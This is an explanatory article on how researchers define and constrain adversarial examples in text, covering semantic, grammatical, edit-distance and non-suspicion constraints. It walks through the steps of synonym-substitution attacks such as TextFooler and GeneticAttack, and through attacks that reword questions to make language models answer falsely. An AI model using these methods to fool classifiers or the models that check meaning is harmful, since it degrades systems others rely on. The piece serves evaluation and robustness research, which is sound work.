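# Defining an adversarial example in natural language: semantic, grammatical, edit-distance and non-suspicion constraints

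## What an adversarial example is, and what changes when the input is text

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The model is often a classifier, which assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "gibbon" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. An attacker starts from an input that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a change that makes the classifier mislabel it, even though a person would still give it the original label. This change is called the perturbation, and it turns the original input into the perturbed input.

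Such perturbations first drew wide attention in photographs, where the change can be too small to see. In text, a reader can see every altered letter, so researchers must state what the perturbed text has to keep: its meaning, its grammar, most of its characters, or the appearance of unaltered text.

### A broad definition and a narrow one

Ian Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write a 2013 paper led by Christian Szegedy. In that paper, as Goodfellow recounts in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), it meant an ordinary picture plus a small or imperceptible perturbation. This narrow definition is still used for images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a picture of a panda and a second picture that looks identical but receives a different, wrong label.

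By 2017 Goodfellow preferred a broader definition. *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (OpenAI, 2017), which he wrote with five co-authors, counts any input as an adversarial example if an attacker built it on purpose to make a model go wrong. This definition doesn't require an original input, or a small distance from one. Goodfellow's illustration is a photograph he took of an apple inside a mesh bag, which a vision model tagged only as "material". The photograph meets the broad definition because he was looking for a strange setting that would fool the model, but it doesn't meet the narrow one because it isn't a slightly changed copy of a clean picture.

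The broad definition also counts failed attempts. Goodfellow wanted this so that researchers could measure a model's error rate on adversarial examples. If only successful attempts counted, that rate would be 100% by definition. He acknowledged in the same lecture that the field had no standard definition.

Most of the work on text discussed here starts from the narrow definition, in which an adversarial example is an altered version of a text that the model handles correctly. So it needs another limit on the alteration to replace "too small to see".

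### How a number stands in for invisibility in images

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel, so it is easy to measure how far one picture is from another. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, limit the change to any single value. They require ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε, where η is the list of changes, ε is the limit, and ‖η‖∞ (the max norm) is the size of the largest change in the list.

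They justify such a ceiling by how cameras and files store pictures. Many digital images use 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. If every change is below that precision, a classifier should not respond to it. In their best-known demonstration, they set ε to 0.007, which matched the smallest bit of an 8-bit picture as the image classifier GoogLeNet represented it. Changes of this size were enough to make GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon.

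Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m and an attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n. For a picture with 150,000 values and an average weight size of 0.01, a step of 0.007 per value adds 10.5 to the sum. Goodfellow and colleagues found that deep networks behave similarly enough for a fast method to work. The method computes the gradient, which gives the direction that increases the model's error for each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction.

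The ceiling lets researchers reuse existing labels when they test a classifier on pictures that nobody has labelled. Labelling each picture by hand is slow and expensive, so they copy the label from the nearest labelled picture. The ceiling should be as large as it can be while the copied label stays correct. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the ceiling exists to keep the change hidden. In tests on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a coarse change, but people can still read the digits easily.

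Even for images, the distance measure has to be chosen with some care. In one comparison of handwritten digits, Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 that were 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance, while a 4 and a noisy copy of the same 4 were 4.8 apart. A Euclidean limit loose enough to allow the noisy copy would also have allowed a change of digit. Under the max norm, the noisy copy was 0.3 from the original, closer than the closest pair of different digits, which were 0.76 apart.

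So a single numerical limit on the change, which a program can check by subtraction, preserves the correct label and, when it is small enough, also hides the change.

### Why text has no ready equivalent

In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) name three differences between images and text as inputs. Text is discrete, changes to it are easy to notice, and small changes can alter its meaning.

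Discreteness is the most basic of these. A pixel can become 0.007 brighter, but a letter or word either changes or stays the same. This also breaks the gradient recipe, which depends on changing the input by an arbitrarily small amount, as Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) explain in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. One workaround is to turn each word into a list of numbers, change those slightly, and take the nearest real word. Alzantot and colleagues objected that replacing every word with a neighbour, without regard to syntax, produces sentences that look odd to a reader.

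An attacker also cannot spread a change to text across thousands of tiny adjustments, as is possible with an image. A photograph has many thousands of pixel values, but a 20-word film review has only 20 words to change, and the reader can see each one.

The third difference is that even a small edit to a text can change its meaning, which is the most serious problem for the idea of a small change. Deleting "not" from a review removes four characters, counting the space, and may reverse its verdict. If the classifier then changes its label from negative to positive, it has made no error, because the correct label has changed too. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with images, where changing individual pixels does not turn a cat into another animal.

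In images, a pixel limit keeps a perturbation small, hard to notice, and unlikely to change the meaning. In text, one of these properties doesn't guarantee the others, because a tiny edit can change the meaning and an edit that preserves the meaning can still be obvious.

### The goal function and the constraints

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, responded by leaving the choice of properties open and fixing only the form of the definition. Let F be the model, x an original input that F handles correctly, and x_adv the perturbed input. The definition has two further parts:

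- a goal function G(F, x_adv), which is true if the model has erred in the way the attacker wants;
- a set of constraints C₁, …, Cₙ, each of which looks at the pair (x, x_adv) and is either true or false.

The attacker's task is to find an x_adv for which

G(F, x_adv) and C₁(x, x_adv) and … and Cₙ(x, x_adv)

are all true. One failed constraint is enough to make the attempt a failure, however badly the model errs.

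The goal function varies with the task. An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Against a translation system, the goal might be to change every word of the output. Morris and colleagues also require, in every case, that the correct output for x still be correct for x_adv. In classification, this means the true label must stay the same. For translation or summarisation, they require only that the correct output keep its meaning.

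Their opening example is a film review in which the attack replaces "film" with "films" and a sentiment classifier changes its label. This satisfies the goal function, but whether the perturbed review is a successful adversarial example also depends on the constraints the attacker chose beforehand. The change is within a limit of one changed character. A constraint on meaning requires a judgement about whether the plural matters in that sentence, and most people would probably say that it does not affect the reviewer's opinion.

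Both older definitions fit roughly into this form. The usual image definition has a single constraint, ‖x − x_adv‖∞ ≤ ε. The broad definition is close to the form with no constraints, although the form still assumes an original input and counts only successful attacks.

Morris and colleagues sorted the constraints in earlier work on text into four types and illustrated each with a perturbation that breaks it. Each perturbation alters the first line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

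| Constraint | What it requires | A perturbed input that violates it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The text keeps its meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | The comparison is now with a different season |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | The verb has the wrong form |
| Edit distance (overlap) | The text stays close to the original in its characters | Sha11 i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | Too many characters differ |
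| Non-suspicion | The text does not look altered | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | "Gonna" clashes with "thee" |

The first version of the paper called the third type "edit distance", after the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The published version calls it "overlap", a broader term that also covers other measures of shared characters or word sequences, but still uses "edit distance" in its tables.

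The rows also show that the constraints are largely independent. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" takes four substitutions and keeps the sentence grammatical, so a generous limit on edit distance would allow it even though the meaning changes. "Compares" adds only one letter and breaks the grammar, but no reader would misunderstand it.

An attacker may combine these types or invent others. The same group built the scheme into open-source software, which Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) describe in *TextAttack*. A page of the software's documentation, *The importance of constraints*, groups the automatic checks under overlap, grammaticality and semantics, with no group for non-suspicion, and then shows how to write a new constraint. The sample constraint allows an attack to replace names only with other names. In the first result, the firms Turner Newall and Federal Mogul in a business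 story become "Knapp Newall" and "Federal Titan", and a news classifier moves the story from business to science and technology. The altered story reports something different from the original, so it would fail a strict test of meaning. But it is still plainly a business story, so the classifier is wrong.

### How a synonym substitution attack works

Most of the evidence on whether attacks meet these constraints concerns synonym substitution attacks, which replace words with supposed synonyms until the model makes a mistake. To find the synonyms, a program needs a numerical proxy for similarity in meaning.

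The usual stand-in is the word vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers for each word. A training procedure sets these numbers from large amounts of text, on the assumption that words which appear in similar contexts have similar meanings. Cosine similarity then compares two vectors by the angle between them. As Zhang and colleagues give it, the formula for vectors p and q is

cos(p, q) = (p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ) / (√(p₁² + … + pₙ²) × √(q₁² + … + qₙ²)).

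Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. For example, with only two numbers per word, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Context alone is a poor guide to synonyms because opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in much the same sentences. Attacks therefore often use "counter-fitted" vectors, which are adjusted to move synonyms closer together and opposites farther apart.

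TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) present in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, shows the whole procedure. It assumes a black-box setting, in which the attacker knows nothing about the inside of the model but can submit texts and see the predicted label with its confidence score. One of its results turns "Perfect performance by the actor" into "Spotless performance by the actor", and a sentiment classifier goes from 99% positive to 100% negative. The steps are these:

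1. Rank the words. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls. If deleting "perfect" took the score from 0.99 to 0.60, the word's importance would be 0.39. When a deletion flips the label, the rise in the wrong label's score counts as well. Common words such as "the" and "when" drop out of the ranking, to protect the grammar.
2. Fetch candidates for the most important word. These are its 50 nearest neighbours among the word vectors, provided that their cosine similarity to it exceeds 0.7.
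3. Filter the candidates. TextFooler keeps only those with the same part of speech as the original word. It then puts each one into the sentence and runs a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. Candidates that bring the cosine similarity between the sentences below a set threshold drop out.
4. Query the model with the survivors. If any of them changes the label, the attack takes the one whose sentence is most similar to the original, and stops.
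5. If none does, keep the replacement that lowers the score of the correct label the most, and go on to the next word in the ranking.

The attack fails if it runs out of words to replace. Attacking BERT, a language model widely used at the time, took Jin and colleagues an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words.

Step 3 is ambiguous in a way that affects the formal scheme. According to the paper's prose, the encoder compares the new sentence with the original, but in the pseudocode it compares the new sentence with the text as the attack has already altered it. Under the pseudocode's version, every single replacement can pass while the text drifts far from the original, so the check no longer constrains the pair (x, x_adv). In the TextAttack software, the choice between the two comparisons is an explicit setting.

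TextFooler searches greedily, making the best available replacement at each step and never going back. GeneticAttack, an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with 60 copies of the original text, each with one word replaced. To make a replacement, it picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and finds up to eight neighbours within a fixed distance among counter-fitted vectors. It keeps the four that a language model scores as fitting the context best, then uses the one that most raises the score of the incorrect target label.

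If no copy fools the classifier, the attack creates a new generation. It keeps the best copy and replaces the others with "children", each of which takes every word at random from one of two parents. Copies with higher scores for the wrong label are more likely to become parents, and every child receives one further replacement. The attack runs for at most 20 generations, and in reviews it may change no more than 20% of the words. In one successful attack, five replacements changed the classifier's label for a review from negative to positive. Two of them turned "terrible acting, terrible plot" into "horrific acting, horrific plot". Another turned "the one part I considered slightly funny" into "the one part I regarded slightly funny", which a careful writer would correct.

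Both papers reported that their attacks fooled the models most of the time, but these success rates are hard to compare. Although the two attacks draw replacements from the same kind of word vectors, they use different search methods and constraints. TextFooler checks the part of speech and the sentence encoding, while GeneticAttack checks the language model's score and the share of words changed. An attack can reach a higher success rate by searching better or by accepting perturbations that a stricter attack would reject, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which happened.

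## Semantics: keeping the meaning

A semantics constraint requires the perturbed input to mean the same as the original. Many attacks include one mainly to preserve the label, because a text that keeps its meaning should also keep its correct output. Morris and colleagues accept this as a general rule but note exceptions. A label can also survive a change of meaning. Two texts can share nearly all their words yet differ in both meaning and label, which causes much of the difficulty in measuring meaning.

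### Meaning, label and wording

A strict definition of "same meaning" is mutual entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, apply this test to reworded questions for language models. Their condition is

Eq(x, x_adv) = Entail(x ⇒ x_adv) and Entail(x_adv ⇒ x).

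"Two bearded men are sitting" entails "Two men are sitting", but not the other way round, so the sentences differ in meaning under a test that requires entailment in both directions.

The label is the correct output for a particular task, so nobody can judge it from the two texts alone. Similar wording is a matter of shared words or characters, which a program can count without any information about what they mean. A few hard cases show how far these properties can separate:

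| Change | Task | Same meaning? | Same label? | Similar wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "why" becomes "wherefore" | Date the English of a passage | Yes | No | Yes |
| "summer's day" becomes "winter's day" | Tell verse from news reports | No | Yes | Yes |
| An irrelevant sentence joins a passage | Answer a question about the passage | No, it adds content | Yes | Yes |
| "riveting" becomes "baffling" | Decide whether a review is positive | No | Doubtful | Yes |

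The "wherefore" case comes from Morris and colleagues, who imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. "Wherefore" is an old synonym of "why", so the swap may keep the meaning but change the correct label. A semantics constraint can't protect the label in this or any other task where the label depends on how a text is phrased, such as guessing its author or the age of reader it suits.

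Changing "summer's" to "winter's" in Shakespeare's line creates the opposite problem. A classifier that labels the original line as verse and the altered line as a news report has clearly made a mistake, but a strict semantics constraint would exclude that mistake because the change alters the line's meaning.

Suppose a passage says that Ada was born in Leeds, and the question asks where she was born. An attacker adds the sentence "Ada's cousin Tom was born in York." The longer passage entails the original, but the original doesn't entail the longer passage, so mutual entailment fails. The correct answer is still Leeds, so a model that now answers York is wrong.

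*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a criterion that would admit this case. The paper measures how much language models' test scores change when the questions contain typos, rewordings or extra material. It calls a perturbation "semantics-preserving" if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. Some of its perturbations therefore add a persona or an emotional phrase to the question. This criterion constrains the label rather than the meaning, which makes sense for a test of accuracy, but two papers that both claim to preserve semantics may enforce different conditions.

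In one TextFooler result, the attack changes "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label goes from positive to negative. Only three words in the sentence differ, but "baffling" and "sappy" are unfavorable, so "negative" may well be the right label. If it is, the attack has counted a correct prediction as a model error. Sentiment tasks are especially prone to this because substituting a word with the opposite sentiment is a good way to lower the correct label's score.

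### Asking people whether the meaning survived

Human judgement is the reference point for every automatic measure of meaning, but people's ratings depend on what they are asked. Earlier studies often asked how "similar" two texts were. Morris and colleagues argue that this inflates the scores, because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. The question was also convenient to ask, because Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where researchers pay people for small tasks, had a ready-made form with a scale from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar".

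Morris and colleagues instead asked people how much they agreed with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." They showed the two texts side by side in random order and highlighted the characters that differed. Ten people rated each pair from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). The researchers propose that a perturbation preserves meaning if its average rating is at least 4 ("Agree").

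Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, give a similar reason for distrusting the older question. They expect paid raters not to check the details when two long documents differ in a few words. This is plausible, but neither group asked people both questions about the same texts. Both groups also directed raters' attention to the changed words, so the presentation, as well as the wording, could have lowered the ratings.

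The threshold of 4 is a convention. An average of 4 can mean that everyone agreed, or that half the raters strongly agreed and the other half were unsure. Raters often disagreed. For the two published attacks that Morris and colleagues studied, an average of about 5.1 of the ten raters chose the most popular of the five answers. This figure somewhat overstates the disagreement because it counts "Agree" and "Strongly Agree" as different answers, but it shows that a single rater would be a poor test.

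### Turning similarity into a threshold

An attack may try thousands of replacements, so it can't consult ten people about each one. It uses a similarity score S instead, and the constraint becomes

C(x, x_adv) is true if S(x, x_adv) ≥ ε,

where ε is a threshold that the attacker chooses. TextFooler sets one threshold for word vectors and another for sentence encodings, which it gets from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE).

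Sentence encoders do reasonably well on general tests. Morris and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.782 between USE's scores and human similarity ratings on a standard set of sentence pairs. A version of BERT trained for the purpose reached 0.865. But a good score on ordinary pairs doesn't guarantee a good score on the pairs an attack produces, which are unusual because they share most of their words and their few differences matter a great deal.

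Papers also state their thresholds in different units, which makes them hard to compare. Some set a minimum cosine similarity, and others set a maximum Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the ends of two vectors. Morris and colleagues prove that the choice makes no difference if every vector has length 1, as is usual for the vectors in these attacks. For two such vectors u and v with an angle θ between them,

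‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² − 2(u · v) + ‖v‖² = 1 − 2 cos θ + 1 = 2 − 2 cos θ.

Requiring a cosine of at least c is therefore the same as requiring a distance of at most √(2 − 2c). A minimum cosine of 0.5 gives a maximum distance of 1, and a minimum of 0.9 gives a maximum of √0.2, or about 0.447. Raising the minimum cosine from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the largest allowed angle from 60 degrees to about 26.

The conversion also lets us compare the two attacks from the previous section. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, list GeneticAttack's limit as a squared distance of 0.5. Setting 2 − 2c = 0.5 gives a minimum cosine similarity of 0.75. Chiang and Lee list TextFooler's minimum as 0.5, as do Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues, but Jin and colleagues give 0.7. Both figures are below 0.75, so TextFooler admits more distant words than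 GeneticAttack.

Sentence-similarity thresholds need the same care. TextFooler's official threshold is 0.841, but this is an angular similarity, 1 − θ/π, with θ in radians. Hauser and colleagues convert it to a cosine similarity of 0.878.

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set the similarity thresholds. They first asked people whether swapping one word for another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and compared the answers with the cosine similarity of each word pair. After setting the minimum for words, they generated perturbed texts at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold, and looked for the threshold at which raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They chose 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, far above TextFooler's settings.

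A threshold chosen this way still misclassifies some texts. Hauser and colleagues object that it excludes many lower-scoring swaps that people had accepted. Lowering the threshold would keep those swaps but also let in more that people reject.

### Whether the substitutes are synonyms

The most direct source of synonyms is WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. Chiang and Lee show how an attack can misuse WordNet, using the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and the only other word in WordNet's set for that sense is "commend". "Recommend" can also mean to push for something, and in that sense its synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". Attacks that use WordNet merge the sets for all senses, so "I highly urge it" becomes a candidate.

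To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee examined an attack called PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), which takes its substitutes from WordNet and applies no further check on meaning. They used 4,140 news stories in which PWWS had fooled BERT, and had a program identify the sense of each original word. PWWS had replaced 26,600 words in total:

- 5,398 of the replacements (20.2%) were synonyms in the sense that the story used;
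- 20,055 (75.4%) were synonyms in some other sense;
- about 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb.

In one of these stories, a scientist analysed a politician's "lineage" instead of his "blood", and "around the world" became "around the cosmos". The classifier sorted stories by topic, and a reader could probably still tell that this one was world news. The 75.4% is therefore an estimate of how often the meaning changed, and the correct label could have changed in far fewer stories.

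The exact split is uncertain because a program assigned the senses. If it wrongly labelled about two-fifths of the mismatches, the true share of matched synonyms would be around half. WordNet also draws fine distinctions, so a synonym from a neighbouring sense may fit well enough. But Chiang and Lee note that even a synonym in the right sense can clash with the words around it.

Other attacks, such as TextFooler with its neighbouring word vectors, don't start from a list of synonyms at all. Some attacks use BERT, which can predict a hidden word from its context. The attack hides the original word and takes BERT's most likely guesses (infilling), or leaves the word visible and takes BERT's most likely outputs at that position (reconstruction). Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates from each source for every word that TextFooler had replaced in a set of news stories, and sorted them with WordNet.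 On average, the 30 words broke down as follows:

| Kind of candidate | Nearest word vectors | BERT infilling | BERT reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Opposite | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

For the word "team" in a headline about a private space flight, the words with the nearest vectors included "squad" but also "appliance" and "computers". BERT's infilling predictions included "helicopter" and "charity", which fit a story about privately funded rockets but don't mean "team". BERT is trained to predict words that suit the context, whether or not they preserve the sentence's meaning.

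These averages make the candidate sets look somewhat worse than they are. WordNet lists very few synonyms for some words, such as "commend", so no method could fill 30 places with synonyms by this count. Also, nobody rated the words in the last row, and some may be acceptable substitutes that WordNet doesn't list. Still, an attack that starts with so many unrelated words depends heavily on its filters.

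### What the similarity filters let through

To test the word-vector filter, Chiang and Lee mixed synonyms in the right sense with one other kind of substitute and measured how well a minimum cosine similarity could keep the synonyms and remove the rest. Changing the minimum affects both precision (the share of kept words that are right) and recall (the share of right words that are kept). The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect filter, and Chiang and Lee take 0.5 as the score of a random one.

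The filter did very well against opposites (0.980), as expected, because researchers had adjusted its word vectors to push opposites apart. It also did fairly well against random words, scoring 0.900 for common words and 0.919 for rare ones. But it scored only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense. Each word has the same vector in every sentence, whether "recommend" means praising a film or pressing for a policy, so the filter has no information about which sense is in use.

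The score fell to 0.433, below chance, against other forms of the same word. "Recommends" tends to lie closer to "recommend" than a true synonym does, so raising the minimum similarity removes true synonyms faster than it removes changed word endings. A stricter check on meaning can therefore push an attack towards bad grammar.

A sentence encoder also processes the surrounding words, but it has little ability to reject nonsense at the similarity thresholds many attacks use. Chiang and Lee took the positions where TextFooler had replaced words and filled between one and ten of them with substitutes of a single kind. Like TextFooler, they used USE to compare each altered text with the original over a window of seven words on either side of the swap. Even when the substitutes were random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher, while many attacks set their minimum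 at around 0.85 or lower.

In this test, replacing a word with its opposite scored almost the same as replacing it with a synonym, whether or not the synonym had the right sense. The ranges of scores overlapped so much that no threshold could separate good swaps from bad ones. Comparing whole texts instead of short windows raised the scores further, because unchanged words made up a larger share of what the encoder compared. Chiang and Lee suggest that sentence encoders do poorly here because most have not been trained to tell apart sentences that share most of their words.

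### How many successful attacks keep the meaning

Hauser and colleagues ran four attacks on BERT, using news stories and Yelp reviews, and had human raters judge the word replacements. For each attack, they drew 100 replaced words to show on their own and another 100 to show inside an 11-word window of text. Raters scored their agreement that the replacement preserved the meaning from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "Neutral", 5 "Somewhat Agree" and 6 "Agree".

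| Attack | Source of substitutes | Average rating, word alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Word vectors | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT's predictions | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

Raters found PWWS's replacements about as good as TextFooler's when they saw only the two words, but much worse when they saw the sentence. We would expect this drop if many of the replacements are real synonyms in the wrong sense. It supports the general direction of Chiang and Lee's count without relying on a program to assign senses.

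BAE had the worst ratings even though it required a cosine similarity of at least 0.936 between sentence encodings, compared with 0.878 for TextFooler and 0.2 for BERT-Attack. So a high threshold for sentence similarity, used alone, did not preserve the meaning.

Yet across all 400 swaps with context, Hauser and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between each similarity score and the chance that raters accepted the swap. This seems to contradict Chiang and Lee's conclusion that the filters don't work. One likely explanation is that the sample included many unrelated words from the BERT-based attacks, which the word-vector filter is good at removing. The filter is much worse at distinguishing a real synonym from a word that is closely related but wrong.

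These ratings concern single swaps, while a successful attack usually changes several words. To get from one to the other, Hauser and colleagues count an attack as "valid" only if every swap in it passes. (They use the word for preserved meaning, a stricter condition than a preserved label.) If q is the share of single swaps that pass, and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words, their estimate is

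P(all swaps pass) ≈ p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

For TextFooler, q is 0.24 if a pass requires a rating above 5, so about 24% of texts with one swap would keep their meaning. This falls to about 6% (0.24 × 0.24) with two swaps and about 1.4% with three. Summing over the actual numbers of changed words, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successes preserve meaning, slightly fewer of PWWS's, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and around 1% of BAE's.

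Multiplying the shares assumes that swaps in the same text pass or fail independently. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but argue that their estimate is probably too high. Most of the attacks choose their final swap to keep the sentence as similar as possible, so the earlier swaps are worse than average. If two swaps had pass rates of 14% and 34% instead of 24% each, both would pass in 4.8% of texts instead of 5.8%. Hauser and colleagues also expect people to judge a text with several changes more harshly, even when each change would pass alone.

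There are also reasons to expect the estimate to be too low. In a text with only one swap, that swap is the final one, so it should be better than average, and these texts contribute a lot to the total. Texts may also differ in how easily their words can be replaced. Suppose swaps pass 48% of the time in half the texts and never in the other half. The average is still 24%, but both swaps pass in 11.5% of two-swap texts, twice the original estimate. Sampling error also matters, because with 100 swaps a measured rate of 24% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, which puts the two-swap figure between about 3% and 10%.

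The figure of 1 to 4% is therefore a rough calculation, not a count of texts that people accepted. But the broader finding holds even if the swaps aren't independent. If only 24% of swaps pass in two-swap texts, both swaps can pass in at most 24% of those texts. The criterion is a more serious problem, because a long review with one poor substitute may still convey the same opinion. A person rating the whole text could accept it, but this method would count it as a failure.

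### When the similarity model makes the mistake

A sentence encoder is also a machine-learning model, so an attack that uses one as a constraint involves two models that can be wrong. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, gives an example from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and the model correctly predicts that the original hypothesis, "Two men are sitting down", follows from it. The attack changes the hypothesis to "Two women are standing down", and the model correctly predicts a contradiction. But USE gives the original and perturbed texts a similarity of 0.93, so an attack with a similarity threshold below that would report a successful adversarial example.

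Morris calls this a second-order adversarial example, a perturbation that fools the model enforcing the constraint. A first-order example keeps the original meaning and fools the model under attack. An attack's success rate normally counts both as errors by the model under attack.

To measure how easily a similarity model can be fooled, Morris attacked it directly. His attack replaces at least three words with their opposites and succeeds if the similarity stays above a threshold. He also ran an ordinary attack that replaces words with WordNet synonyms and uses the same similarity model as its constraint. He then plotted the two attacks' success rates against each other at each threshold. With a good constraint, the synonym attack succeeds often at thresholds where the attack using opposites still rarely does, which gives a larger area under the curve.

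He compared USE with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts using BERT's context-dependent vectors. USE scored higher in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, with areas from 0.383 to 0.730, compared with 0.290 to 0.590 for BERTScore. This was surprising because BERTScore had done better than sentence encoders on an earlier test with misleading paraphrases. However, Chiang and Lee's results with opposites show that USE is still not reliable.

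Morris also found that the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the attack with opposites at any given threshold. He takes this to suggest that most reported adversarial examples may be first-order. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because nobody checked whether the synonym swaps kept the meaning, and Chiang and Lee's count suggests that many WordNet swaps don't. The attack with opposites also had to change at least three words, while the synonym attack could stop after one.

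For support, Morris cites studies in which people judged that the meaning was preserved about 65% of the time. But the results Morris and colleagues published are average ratings (3.28 out of 5 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack), which don't show what share of texts passed.

### Language models as judges of meaning

Researchers now often use a large language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Such a model can catch reversals that similarity scores miss. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found that a sentence about a project's "complete success" and its opposite about "complete failure" scored 0.82 with USE but 1 out of 10 with the language model GPT-4o. However, language-model judges also passed some texts whose content had changed.

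*SECA* (Liang et al., 2025) compares an automatic check of meaning directly with human judgment. The attack rewords questions to make a language model give false answers, and a second language model checks that each rewording is equivalent to the original. Two annotators with at least an undergraduate education in science or engineering judged the same material. The checker's judgments matched one annotator's in 86.5% of cases and the other's in 80.8%.

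Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so they also report Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the first annotator, chance agreement is about 0.49, so κ = (0.865 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.735. For the second, κ was 0.629. Liang and colleagues call this reasonably strong agreement.

However, the checker's errors were all on the lenient side. It accepted every rewording that either annotator accepted, but the annotators rejected 22.6% and 32.3% of the rewordings it accepted. Leniency is a bad kind of error for an attack's constraint because the attack searches for texts that pass, and any text that passes wrongly can count towards the success rate.

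Romanou and colleagues report a much higher rate of preserved meaning. They had a language model judge 100 samples for each combination of test and perturbation, and three experts labelled more samples of the changes most likely to damage a question, such as typos and deleted words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, all the crucial information remained. Their criterion is easier to meet because it only requires keeping the information needed to answer the question. Their perturbations also follow fixed recipes, so they aren't chosen to exploit the judge's errors.

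Sharma and colleagues do run such a search. Their final test of whether a reworded question succeeds is mutual entailment with the original, as judged by a language model. Some of their attacks try thousands of small edits, and testing every candidate this way would take too much computation, so those attacks require a minimum cosine similarity between sentence encodings while they search. Another attack uses the judge during the search. A language model proposes rewordings and receives a score for the false content they provoke, minus a large penalty whenever the judge finds the question no longer equivalent.

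This keeps the search away from obvious changes of meaning, but it also rewards rewordings that the judge wrongly accepts, so second-order adversarial examples can arise as they do with sentence encoders. A final check by people, or by a judge not used in the search, would help find them.

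## Grammaticality: adding no errors

A grammaticality constraint, as Chiang and Lee put it, requires the perturbed input to have no new grammatical errors relative to the original. "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" violates this constraint because "shall" needs the plain form "compare", although the line would satisfy a semantics constraint.

Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who alters a plagiarised paper until a plagiarism checker no longer recognises it. The altered paper is of little use if it is full of grammatical errors. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) also point out, in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, that a grammar checker can easily detect a text with such errors.

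### Errors added and errors present

In one example, TextFooler changes "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick". The original has no verb, so a rule requiring complete sentences would reject it even before the attack. A rule against adding errors would not count the missing verb, because both versions lack one. The added error is "grates", which appears where the phrase needs an adjective.

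If E(t) is the number of errors in a text t, the simplest version of the constraint is

C(x, x_adv) is true if E(x_adv) ≤ E(x).

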